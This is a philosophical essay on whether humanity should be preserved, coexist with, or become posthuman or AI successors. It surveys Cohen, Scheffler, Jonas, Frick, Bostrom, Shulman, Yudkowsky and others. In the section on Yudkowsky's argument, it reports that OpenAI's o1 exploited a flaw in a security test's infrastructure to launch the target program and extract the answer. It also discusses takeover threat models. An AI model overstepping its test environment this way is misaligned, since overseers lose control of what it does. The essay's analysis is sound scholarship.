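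Cohen thought human beings have both kinds of value, because they are valuable creatures of a particular sort and because they are us. He would not even want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, since he suspected that some of them, such as envy, help make human beings the particular creatures we cherish. He also imagined a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called this a "ghastly scenario". It may be, but people with pacemakers, artificial hips and cochlear implants have already begun this process, and their families are probably pleased with the results.

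Cohen held that justice always outweighs his bias. He also believed that society should correct for bad luck, and nobody chooses their genes, so Pugh and colleagues point out that he might have had to support enhancing people who were born with fewer talents. Some enhancements would also preserve something valuable, such as a drug that lets a man keep his hearing, memory and strength for another thirty years.

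Cohen wanted All Souls to remain the same college, but he did not object to every improvement. Pugh and colleagues contrast installing plumbing and electricity, which left it the same college, with building a glass tower in the middle of the main quad. They conclude that Cohen's view limits how we may change human beings but does not rule out changing them.

The history of the college suggests that this limit may be quite loose. Its founders in 1438 wanted the fellows to pray for the dead, including those who died in the wars with France, and for more than five centuries all the fellows were men. If it is still the same college, a thing can survive a long series of respectful changes that leave it very different from how it began. A defender of the preservation view could accept small changes and refuse large ones, as the philosopher Nicholas Agar does with enhancement, but small changes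 add up. Cohen's argument is therefore a strong objection to exchanging humanity for Shiller's artificial beings, but a much weaker objection to five centuries of gradual transformation.

### Whether this is status quo bias

Cohen denied that his conservatism supports status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to expose. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, thinks that it does, but argues that the bias is sometimes rational.

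It is not rational to keep something merely because it exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make the British drive on the right without expense or disruption, by changing all the road signs, habits and memories overnight. Parliament would have no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now, since driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake. Children, however, are valuable for their own sake. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones, even if the new ones were better behaved.

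Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can use the same idea to answer the reversal test. She can say that a large change in either direction would damage valuable things that exist now, such as our ways of life, without claiming that the present level is the best possible. Nebel calls this a "merely partial rescue", because the reasons to raise intelligence may still be stronger. He shows that a preference for the status quo can be reasonable if Cohen is right, but he offers no new argument for Cohen's principle.

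The principle favours human beings because they already exist, so if posthumans had replaced us, it would favour keeping the posthumans. It would also have favoured keeping *Homo erectus* over replacing them with people like us. This does not refute Cohen, since parents would have loved a different child if they had had one, yet they don't want to swap the child they have. But it means his argument doesn't show that the human form is better than others or that anyone should restore it once it has gone.

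How much the argument protects also depends on why we should conserve valuable things. In a later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel prefers an explanation based on concern for beings whose lives can go well or badly. On this view, we should keep Jessie mainly for Jessie's sake. The same concern would rule out killing people to make room for happier ones, but it would support any enhancement that was good for the person who had it. It also gives us little reason to ensure that the next generation is human, because nobody in that generation exists yet.

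Other explanations would protect more. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we become attached to valuable things in our lives and that severing these attachments is painful. Many people are attached to the human species, so they have this reason to keep it, though their great-grandchildren might not share the attachment if they grew up among posthumans. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, could explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. The human population in Shiller's comparison would then be somewhat more valuable because of its long history. Nobody knows how much more, and posthumans who descended from us might have some of that added value too.

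### Why we need people to come after us

Samuel Scheffler's argument about the infertile world, which does not depend on the value of existing things, appears in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) alongside a doomsday scenario. In that scenario, you live to a normal old age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Your life would be no shorter, yet Scheffler expects that most people would be horrified and that many of their projects would begin to seem pointless.

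Scheffler thinks we would be devastated even in the infertility scenario, where the only people missing are strangers who were never born. If so, our distress at humanity's end is not only grief for children and friends who would die young. He points out that we already know everyone now alive will die, and most of us stay fairly cheerful about it. He concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or even that of the people we love.

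He may be overestimating how bad people would feel, since no one has run the experiment. A more puzzling difficulty is that humanity will end in any case. In the film *Annie Hall*, a boy, Alvy Singer, stops doing his homework because the expanding universe will one day break apart, and the audience laughs at him. *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston's review of the book in Boston Review, recommends forgetting about our eventual doom, because thinking about it is demoralising and useless. But if each generation's lives get much of their value from the next generation, the last generation's misfortune seems to reduce the value of all earlier lives, including ours. Johnston has compared this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with the money of later ones.

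Scheffler can reply that we need only enough successors, not an endless line of them. A doctor looking for a cure wants patients to benefit from it for a long time, but she need not care about the heat death of the universe. The value of some things, such as a good dinner or a walk with a friend, hardly depends on successors. Every generation, including the last, would then have something of value.

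Danaher used Scheffler's scenario to argue that robots could be our heirs, and posthumans descended from us would have a better claim. Whether they would be adequate heirs depends on the project they inherit. Heirs who cannot get cancer would fulfil the aim of people trying to cure it. A composer of string quartets has more to worry about, since people used to the posthuman music Bostrom imagined might hear her quartets as we hear lift music. Parents who teach their children to fast, mourn and pray for the dead might also wonder what would remain of these customs among people who rarely died.

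We have already disappointed our own ancestors in this way. Monks spent their lives copying prayer books that we now display behind glass. They would presumably have preferred us to pray, but their project would have fared worse if no one had survived to open the books. Posthumans who grew gradually out of human societies, and who still cared about some of what we had begun, could probably give our projects most of what they need from the future. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us a reason to want heirs, and to want them to understand us, but it does not require them to keep our bodies, lifespans or intelligence.

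It also doesn't make ending humanity permanently wrong. In a paper on how our species should end, Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging it will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favour hastening the end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between these two kinds of reasons. Shiller could welcome this, since some generation has to be the last whatever we do. But the last generation would have a strong complaint if earlier people had arranged for it to be the last when humanity could easily have gone on.

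### Jonas and the duty to have successors

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought the future of humanity should not depend on whether the living happen to care about it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier moral philosophy had taken the existence of future people for granted because nobody could do much about it. Technology had changed that, so he proposed a new duty to act so that the effects of our actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

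Jonas thought Kant's ethics could not supply this duty. Kant tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow without contradicting ourselves. But someone can, without contradiction, prefer a short and brilliant future for humanity to an endless and mediocre one, and want everyone else to prefer it too, however alarming that preference is.

Jonas thought we have a duty to ensure that humanity continues, and that we owe it to the idea of humanity rather than to future individuals, who have no right to be born. He reasoned that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for anything, so our first responsibility is to make sure such beings always exist. This inference is doubtful. The ability to make promises gives us a reason to keep the ones we make, but it is much less clear that it gives us a reason to ensure that somebody will always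 be making promises.

The word "genuine" matters because Jonas was less concerned with whether future people would be happy than with whether they could still live up to the duty of being truly human. Drugs or conditioning could make people contented while destroying their capacity for responsibility, and he would count that as a failure even if nobody complained. His imperative therefore rules out that future as well as human extinction. It doesn't obviously rule out posthumans, who might be more responsible than we are.

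He did argue for keeping something like our present lifespan. If people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children, and the world would lose newcomers who see everything for the first time. Very long lives would have a similar effect. If the population stayed at eight billion and everyone lived for a thousand years, there would be about eight million births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. People in such a world might become rather set in their ways. But there would still be children, and adults who stayed physically young might also stay curious for longer. Having fewer newcomers is therefore a real drawback of long life, but it does not prove that we should refuse it.

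Jonas also held that when the whole of humanity is at stake, we should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. In his view, no one may gamble with the existence of the species, however great the possible benefit. This is a powerful objection to building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. It has less force against modest changes that people could reverse if they went badly.

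### Humanity as something to cherish

Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) without deriving it from responsibility. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the proper response is to cherish and protect it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups this view with Cohen's because both treat humanity as something to conserve.

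Frick is partly responding to the view that extinction would be bad because it would prevent so many happy lives. He objects that if only the number of happy lives mattered, it would be just as good for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out as for the same number to live over a much longer period. Someone who cherishes humanity has a reason to prefer the longer history. She need not want as many people as possible, just as someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza need not want more sphinxes.

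The comparison between humanity and the Sphinx comes from Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks it fails. In *‘Humanity’* she points out that the Sphinx can survive without anyone making another, whereas humans die. Humanity is more like a forest. We can cherish a forest without wanting more forests, but someone has to keep planting trees. Frick's view must likewise give us a reason to keep having children, though it need not say how many.

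Frick thinks humanity has special value because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and its sense of history. He also wants it to flourish, not merely survive. Finneron-Burns tests this kind of view by imagining a virus that leaves everyone alive but removes their ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but most of what we value about humanity would be gone. The case seems to show that the capacities matter more than the species.

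If we value humanity only for its capacities, other beings could replace us. Finneron-Burns imagines uploaded minds or conscious machines that reason, make discoveries and have rich cultures. They might flourish more than we do, and we would then have no reason to mind that humans had gone. Frick's argument would count against extinction without successors, but not against Shiller's proposal.

She avoids this conclusion by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She suggests that bodies belong in the definition because it matters to us that our own kind reasons, has a culture and flourishes, an idea she takes from Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humans. She adds that a future with intelligent machines and no people would be no better than human extinction. This is hard to believe, because even someone who strongly prefers human musicians could think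 a universe full of happy machine musicians better than one containing only rock.

A definition of humanity also can't settle what we should value. If Bostrom counts posthumans as part of humanity and Finneron-Burns does not, they can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Frick would do better to borrow from Cohen and say that we should cherish this particular bearer of reason and art, not just the reason and art. That would explain why we shouldn't exchange this bearer for a better one.

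This combination gives a good argument against replacement. Its implications for transformation are less clear, because forests change too. After the last ice age, birch and pine spread over much of Britain, and oak, elm and lime later took their place in many woods. Someone who cherished a birch and pine wood would have been right to stop developers from clearing it for a factory, but she would not have had to keep oaks from growing there.

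### Dignity and the gifts of nature

People who oppose human enhancement because they want to keep human nature as it is are often called "bioconservatives". *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* gives Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama as examples. Kass, who chaired the US council that produced *Beyond Therapy*, thinks we should respect "the special gift that is our own given nature". He says that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too.

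In his 2005 paper on posthuman dignity, Bostrom replies that some of nature's gifts are poisoned. Cancer, malaria and dementia are natural, and so are the human tendencies towards murder, torture and racism. We already refuse as many of these gifts as we can. Bostrom's examples don't show that we should refuse the rest, but they do show that Kass needs some way other than naturalness to tell which gifts deserve respect. The comparison with the cockroach doesn't help either, because the man would lose his speech, his friends and nearly everything else he cares about, while the posthuman in Bostrom's story keeps them all and adds to them.

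Kass fears that people who master their own nature will end up feeble and shallow, like the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom objects that those people are not posthumans. Their rulers have deliberately stunted the intelligence and independence of most of them, so they have less of the capacities that transhumanists want to increase. Bostrom is right about this, but Kass could reply that he was predicting what people would do with the technology, whatever transhumanists hope. Governments and companies might well find contented people more convenient than brilliant ones. In that case, Kass's objection is to misuse of the technology, which people could in principle prevent without giving up every enhancement.

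Elsewhere Kass argues more specifically for keeping human life short. He thinks that mortality makes us serious and makes courage possible, and that the immortal gods of Greek myth could not be noble because they had nothing to lose. That may be true of the gods, but posthumans with very long lives could still drown or burn to death, and they would have more to lose than we have. A woman who expected another nine hundred good years and ran into a burning house to save a child would be braver than most of us ever have to be.

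Bostrom thinks the word "dignity" confuses the debate because it has two meanings. It can mean moral status, including a right to basic respect that nobody can take away. It can also mean excellence or nobility, which some people have much more of than others. He argues that posthumans could have both. He says a person's dignity depends on what she is and could become, not on her pedigree.

Fukuyama is mainly concerned with moral status. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argues that people have equal rights because they share some essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that remains when we disregard differences such as skin colour, wealth and talent. He fears that if we alter human nature, we may lose the basis for treating everyone as an equal. Bostrom replies that there is no fixed amount of moral status to share out. Western societies came to recognise women, men without property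 and people of other races as equals without demoting anybody, and they could extend the same recognition to posthumans.

This history is less reassuring than Bostrom suggests, because men who denied women the vote for being less rational were mistaken, whereas posthumans who thought us less rational would be correct. A better reply to Fukuyama is that we don't make rights depend on intelligence even now. A physics professor and a person who can barely read get one vote each, and someone with severe dementia keeps the right not to be tortured. So people can have equal rights without having equal abilities, though nobody has tested this with differences as large as those Bostrom has in mind.

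### Being born and being designed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects more to the way parents might produce posthumans than to posthumans themselves. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he worries that a child who learned her parents had chosen her genes might not feel like the author of her own life. A daughter can dispute the way she was raised and give up the violin, but she cannot reject her genes in the same way. Her parents would have made a decision about her that she could never make about them, which might undermine the equality between free people. Habermas accepts genetic treatment of serious disease because we can safely assume the child would agree to it.

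Jonas had a related fear, which he called the future bondage of the living to the dead. Bostrom answers that later generations will have better technology and will be able to make themselves less intelligent or less healthy if they wish. This answer would work for height or memory, but less well if parents had chosen what their children want, because the children would then have no wish to undo the choice.

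Bostrom replies to Habermas that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much choice as one whose genes came by chance, and possibly more, since health and talent open up more lives than they close off. He notes that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted terrible psychological harm to children who discovered that they came from a test tube. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, no one would ban it on the ground that a girl might one day learn where her skill with the violin came from.

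These examples show that Habermas may have exaggerated the psychological harm. They don't entirely answer him, because he is concerned with the relationship between parent and child as well as the number of options the child has. A son could have many talents and still resent being his father's design. However, parents can already exert alarming power over children by ordinary means, as the parents of chess prodigies and child actors sometimes do, so it would be strange to object only when the means are genetic.

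Even if Habermas is right, several routes to a posthuman future remain open. His objection doesn't apply to adults who change themselves. It also doesn't clearly apply to a lottery in which a machine picks enhancements at random from a safe list, since nobody would have designed the child. He is protecting one feature of the present human form, that no other person decides what we will be like when we are born. That feature may be important, but children could keep it even if they were enhanced to live for five hundred years.

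### The Catholic defence and the missing blueprint

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), whose Latin title means "magnificent humanity", concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of workers in the industrial age. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because the Church now faced another industrial revolution and new threats to human dignity, justice and work.

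The Catholic tradition behind the encyclical teaches that God made every person in his own image, as a unity of body and soul, so a person's worth does not depend on how clever or capable they are. On this view, a newborn baby and a man in a coma have the same dignity as a Nobel laureate, and a machine that surpassed all three would not have more. Shiller's comparison would then be a mistake, because it ranks lives by how well they go and treats the people who live them as replaceable. In 2004 the Church's International Theological Commission also rejected genetic modification to produce a superhuman being.

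For believers, this argument probably offers the strongest protection of any here. It won't persuade people who do not think God made us, though many of them also believe that a newborn and a Nobel laureate matter equally. Even for Christians, it is not quite a defence of our present form. In Genesis, Methuselah lives 969 years. Christians also hope for a resurrection in which God will transform their bodies, and Dante invented an Italian verb, *trasumanar*, for passing beyond the human in Paradise. Christians expect to become something greater than they are now, but as a gift from God rather than through technology.

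Shannon Vallor rejects replacing humans with machines, without appealing to God. She agrees with Ortega y Gasset that people have to make themselves, so she thinks there is no human blueprint for conservatives to protect. People have made themselves into monks, nurses, pirates and citizens of republics, and none of these is clearly the original design.

This overlooks how much the monk and the pirate have in common. Both were helpless as infants, took about twenty years to grow up, needed sleep and other people, and expected to die within a century. A baby from the last ice age, raised today, could probably learn to fly an airliner. This weakens Bostrom's suggestion that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, since we differ from hunter-gatherers mainly in our tools and education. Human beings have remade their lives many times with roughly the same bodies and brains, so there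 is a human form to preserve, even if nobody designed it.

Vallor wants to protect our freedom to keep shaping ourselves. She fears that AI trained on records of the past will reflect our old habits back at us, and that we will come to rely on it for choices we ought to make ourselves. A society could lose this freedom by handing its decisions to such machines, even if its people's genes never changed. A society that chose to lengthen its people's lives after long argument, and could still reverse the decision, might remain free in Vallor's sense.

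## Could ordinary humans live on beside their successors?

Cohen wanted to keep human beings much as they are, and Bostrom wants people to be free to become something else. According to the coexistence view, both wishes could be met as long as neither was imposed on everybody. People who wanted to change could do so, and the rest would keep a secure place of their own, with enough land and energy to raise children like themselves. The two groups would not have to agree on which form of life was best, just as the Catholics and Protestants of Europe eventually stopped fighting without agreeing about the Mass.

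The Amish already live somewhat as ordinary humans might live beside posthumans. They travel by horse and buggy among people who drive and fly, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court exempted their children from compulsory high school. They also depend on the restraint of a society that could easily overpower them, as ordinary humans would in a posthuman world.

Some people who expect superintelligence hope that ordinary humans can live on beside their successors. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Torres, who dislikes the plan, says it ends with people handing all power to trustworthy AIs, and that the hope behind it is for a superintelligence to transform "those who want to be transformed". According to Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, the transhumanist Ben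 Goertzel calls the people who might persist into a posthuman era "legacy humans".

### What a solar system is worth

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people the resources of space could support. It takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about ten trillion stars. An average star might sustain ten billion biological humans. A planet-sized computer powered by the same star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star might support 10²⁵ digital minds.

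Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If posthumans took all of it except one solar system, ordinary humans would have at most one part in 100 billion, or 0.000000001%. This loss to posthumans can be compared with a delay in settling space. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which puts the value of the whole future at roughly a billion years of delay. By that measure, giving up one solar system forever would lose about as much value as starting to settle the galaxy four days late.

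Shulman and Bostrom (2020) offer humans far more in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They discuss "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get much more well-being than humans from the same resources, perhaps because they needed fewer resources to live, thought thousands of times faster or felt pleasures that no human brain can produce. They compare three ways society could divide its resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. If only total well-being counts, they say, the third option would be about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, they think it might be over 90% as good as having everything themselves.

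The 99.99% figure is right if well-being rises in proportion to resources. The 90% figure is a guess, but a rough calculation suggests it is reasonable. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and ten trillion suns give out roughly 10²⁶ times as much. If every tenfold increase in resources does people the same amount of good, taking 0.01% would give them about 85% of the benefit of taking everything, because they would get 22 such increases instead of 26. If people are satisfied sooner than this, the figure could easily pass 90%.

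Bostrom notes that Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically higher well-being than many people of modest means. He adds that future technology might turn extra resources into longer lives and greater minds, with no obvious point at which more resources stop helping. So the split is most attractive to people who want to stay roughly as they are. A utilitarian should also prefer it to a struggle for everything, unless her chance of winning is above 99.99%.

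But even a tiny share of a galaxy is enormous. The table applies Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ digital minds per star to a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

| Left to ordinary humans | Share of the galaxy | Digital minds it could support instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million stars | 0.01% | 10³² |
| One solar system | 1 part in 100 billion | 10²⁵ |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 part in 220 billion billion | About 5 × 10¹⁵ |

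A solar system with ten billion humans would take the place of a million billion digital minds per human. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) reports a longtermist figure of 10⁴⁵ people per century in the Milky Way, a billion times what Bostrom's numbers imply. The human share is the same on either estimate, but the higher one means more lives forgone. Someone who thinks in shares will therefore think coexistence gives up almost nothing, while someone who counts lives, as Shiller's argument encourages us to do, will think it gives up an enormous amount.

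### Whether anyone would keep us

Torres argues that wanting posthumans while rejecting replacement is unstable. Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would contribute nothing to its science, economy or politics, but would still use resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. Torres asks why anyone would expect us to last more than a brief moment. The Truthdig article adds that some transhumanists are merely indifferent to our survival, but treats this "extinction neutralism" as practically the same as wanting us gone.

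Torres is right that coexistence will last only if somebody powerful wants it to. The weak step in Torres's argument is the inference that useless humans would disappear. People spend a good deal on things they have no use for, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that most of us think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support. Their examples are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

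Torres also gives the white rhino as an example of an animal whose survival is irrelevant to our economic and political systems. Hunters had reduced the southern white rhino to fewer than a hundred animals by about 1900, but conservationists brought it back to well over ten thousand. The last male northern white rhino died in 2018, leaving two females. Neither kind was useful to the economy, and their fates depended instead on how many armed people wanted to protect them and how many wanted their horns.

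Even successors who take morality seriously might not protect us. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on a simple utilitarian view, once there are super-beneficiaries, beings who gain far more well-being from resources than we do, we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish once it stops being useful. Posthumans who accepted this view would threaten us because of their principles. Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that such beings' strong claims to resources give humans a reason not to create them.

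### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, written for MIRI, the institute he co-founded. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for the Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not give you $77. He could easily afford to, but being rich doesn't make him want to.

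Humans could not count on buying the sunlight either. Since David Ricardo, economists have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of these batches. If each country makes its own thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes thirty extra buns and trades them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

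The example assumes that Sylvania will go on existing, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. It now has more than six million horses, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. This recovery fits Yudkowsky's argument as well as the decline does, since it came from affection for horses rather than the value of their labour.

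His argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting nearly all the sunlight, but a more relaxed one might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that AI companies will not stop at building relaxed ones, because the persistence that makes an AI good at hard problems also makes it profitable. As an example of this persistence, he cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and made the copy print the answer.

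This is a good reply to people who rely on the size of the solar system. It is weaker if the superintelligence cares about us slightly, since one that devoted a billionth of its resources to human survival could leave the gap. Yudkowsky agrees that concern for us would be enough, though he does not think anyone knows how to produce it. He says a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of us need 800 billion watts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. However, a mind that was only mildly fond of humans might keep just a few thousand of them, or a recording.

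### The cost of staying the same

Even among friendly posthumans, people who stayed ordinary might not earn enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom explain that software copies itself quickly, so digital workers could multiply until their wages fell to the cost of running one more of them, which could be less than a human needs to buy food. Altman's claim that we must merge with machines to survive would then apply even to people who only wanted a job.

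Governments might respond with a basic income. If they divided $100 trillion a year among ten billion humans, each would receive $10,000. If a trillion digital minds had an equal claim to the money, everyone would receive about $99, which might keep a digital mind in comfort but would not feed a person for long. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for humans, because the money needed to keep a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

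To avoid this, a society would have to favour humans over minds that matter at least as much, or limit how fast digital minds could multiply. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would restrict that too, perhaps by making parents put up money for each child's support.

People who owned land or shares might not need wages, because they could live on the rent and dividends of a much richer economy. The poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth, so somebody would have to give them a stake first. A reader's comment on *AI 2040* discusses an epilogue in which everyone gets a claim to about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or a thousand stars each in Bostrom's supercluster alone. The reader doubts that most people would sell their claims cheaply, as the scenario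 seems to expect, or that there would be enough money on Earth to buy them.

Parents might choose enhancement for social reasons as well as financial ones, because an ordinary child would be unable to follow what her cousins were talking about. Ireland made Irish its first official language and teaches it to most children, yet in the 2022 census only about 72,000 people said they spoke it daily outside education. This can happen without anyone forbidding Irish, because English is more useful. Ordinary humans could dwindle in the same way while keeping all their rights. If people chose enhancement freely, a defender of the coexistence view would have little to complain about, but a defender of the preservation view would still have lost what she wanted to preserve.

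### Law, loyalty and distance

Bostrom thinks fears that posthumans would threaten ordinary humans are partly unfounded, and that there are better responses than broad bans on technology. He points out that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could band together and enslave the rest, but they don't. This is reassuring if enhancement produces many small differences, so that posthumans and ordinary humans have friends, relatives and business partners in common. But tall people also need short people's work and can be killed by them, and the same might not be true of posthumans and ordinary humans.

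The law has a worse record of protecting the weaker side when the stronger side wants its land and needs little else from it. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The Sioux eventually won compensation based on the treaty, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

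Voting might not protect humans either, because digital minds could vastly outnumber them and, under ordinary democratic rules, rewrite property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share a single vote with their copies. They also propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the agreement with humans and will design later generations to want the same.

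Critics might object that this amounts to breeding loyal subjects. Habermas worried about parents choosing a child's genes, and here the creators would choose a digital mind's political opinions. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give the mind some preferences, since there is no natural default. They add that a light preference for respecting humans need not cause the mind inner conflict or interfere with its other activities. This reply seems fair if humans want a solar system to live in, but much weaker if they want digital minds as servants.

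The successors' loyalty would also have to last. If each generation of digital minds had a 99.9% chance of keeping the agreement, the agreement would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand generations, and digital generations could be very short. The odds would be better if loyal minds could correct the lapses of others. Humans would need to arrange all this before the successors exist, because the human bargaining position will be strongest then.

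*Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warns that AI persons might differ from us so radically that peaceful coexistence in the same geographical space would be impossible. The natural solution is for posthumans to take the other stars and leave us this one, but a civilisation that wants matter and energy for computers would then be giving up nearly everything initially within its reach. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth.

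At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would take more than 42 years to reach the next star and about a million years to cross the galaxy. Reserving the whole solar system for humans would therefore be a great sacrifice for early successors and almost none for late ones, so humans would have to get through the early period. Reserving only the Earth and its sunlight would be a small sacrifice from the start. A reader commenting on *On Eating the Sun* predicts that any vaguely democratic system would leave the Sun alone, because most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. That seems plausible as long as those people make up most of the electorate.

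### A reserve or a country

If the arrangement did last, ordinary humans might live like animals in a reserve. Bernal expected a human zoo, and the Truthdig article describes a possible future in which legacy humans live in pens like gorillas, or as pets whose owners feed them every day.

Living under the protection of a stronger power need not be like that. Monaco has fewer than 40,000 inhabitants and relies on France for its defence. It could not resist a French invasion, but nobody thinks of it as a zoo, because its people can leave, know that they depend on France and largely govern themselves. Bernal's humans would not have known they were in captivity. Ordinary humans who ran their own affairs, and could become posthuman if they changed their minds, would be more like the people of Monaco than like gorillas. They would still have no say over the future of the galaxy, but very few people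 now have much influence over what happens to the Earth.

A proof that humans would keep the Earth, its sunlight and their own government for as long as the Sun shone would refute Yudkowsky's objection and Torres's claim that we would soon die out. Both are predictions about how powerful beings will treat people they do not need. The proof would not settle disagreements about what matters. Shiller could still regret that the sunlight was not used for the 5 × 10¹⁵ happy minds it might have supported. Others could still mind that humanity had become a small power in a universe run by others, or that its young people kept leaving.

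Nobody can yet prove that ordinary humans could live safely beside their successors. Shulman and Bostrom say that it is easier to describe a future in which both do well than to find an arrangement that keeps one from harming the other. Anyone who wants coexistence therefore has a reason to delay creating the successors until someone finds such an arrangement.

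## Would a transformed humanity still be us?

On the transformation view, people could become the successors themselves, rather than just have a protected place beside them. This would be good for them only if they survived the change. A woman who hopes to celebrate her 170th birthday does not want somebody else to celebrate it with her memories. Similarly, humanity as a whole could change so much that it would in effect be replaced.

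### What survival consists in

Someone who says after a divorce that she is a different person is still the person who got married, since the marriage she ended was her own. Philosophers of personal identity ask what makes her the same person.

According to the theory of psychological continuity, you are the person who went to bed last night because your memories, intentions and character grew out of that person's. Overlapping chains of such links connect you to a child whose days you have mostly forgotten. According to the theory of bodily continuity, you are a particular living organism, whatever happens to your memories. Many people hold the simpler view that a further fact, perhaps a soul, settles whether some future person is you, and that the answer is always yes or no.

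Derek Parfit denied that there is any such further fact. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) explains his view by comparing persons with nations. If we know how far the people, territory, culture and politics of England carried on after 1066, we know everything there is to know about whether it was still the same nation, and any remaining question is about which words to use. Parfit thought the same was true of persons. He concluded that we have reason to care about psychological continuity rather than identity. The two normally occur together, but psychological continuity can occur without identity.

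Parfit argued for this with cases in which one person becomes two. Suppose a machine copies your mind into a computer and destroys your body, and that you would survive as the upload. Now suppose it makes two uploads. They can't both be you, because they are different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. So it seems that neither is you. But the first upload is exactly as it would have been without the second, and it would be absurd to think that an extra copy had killed you.

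### Three ways to change

Slow enhancement of a living body is the easiest change to survive. Bostrom imagines a scientist permanently switching off his ageing while he sleeps. The scientist might worry that a failed treatment would stop him from waking up, but he would not worry that a successful one would. The philosopher Walter Glannon objects that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because the later self would not remember the early life and the early self would have made no plans for the later one. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that better memory would solve the problem of forgetting. He adds that if Glannon were right, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up.

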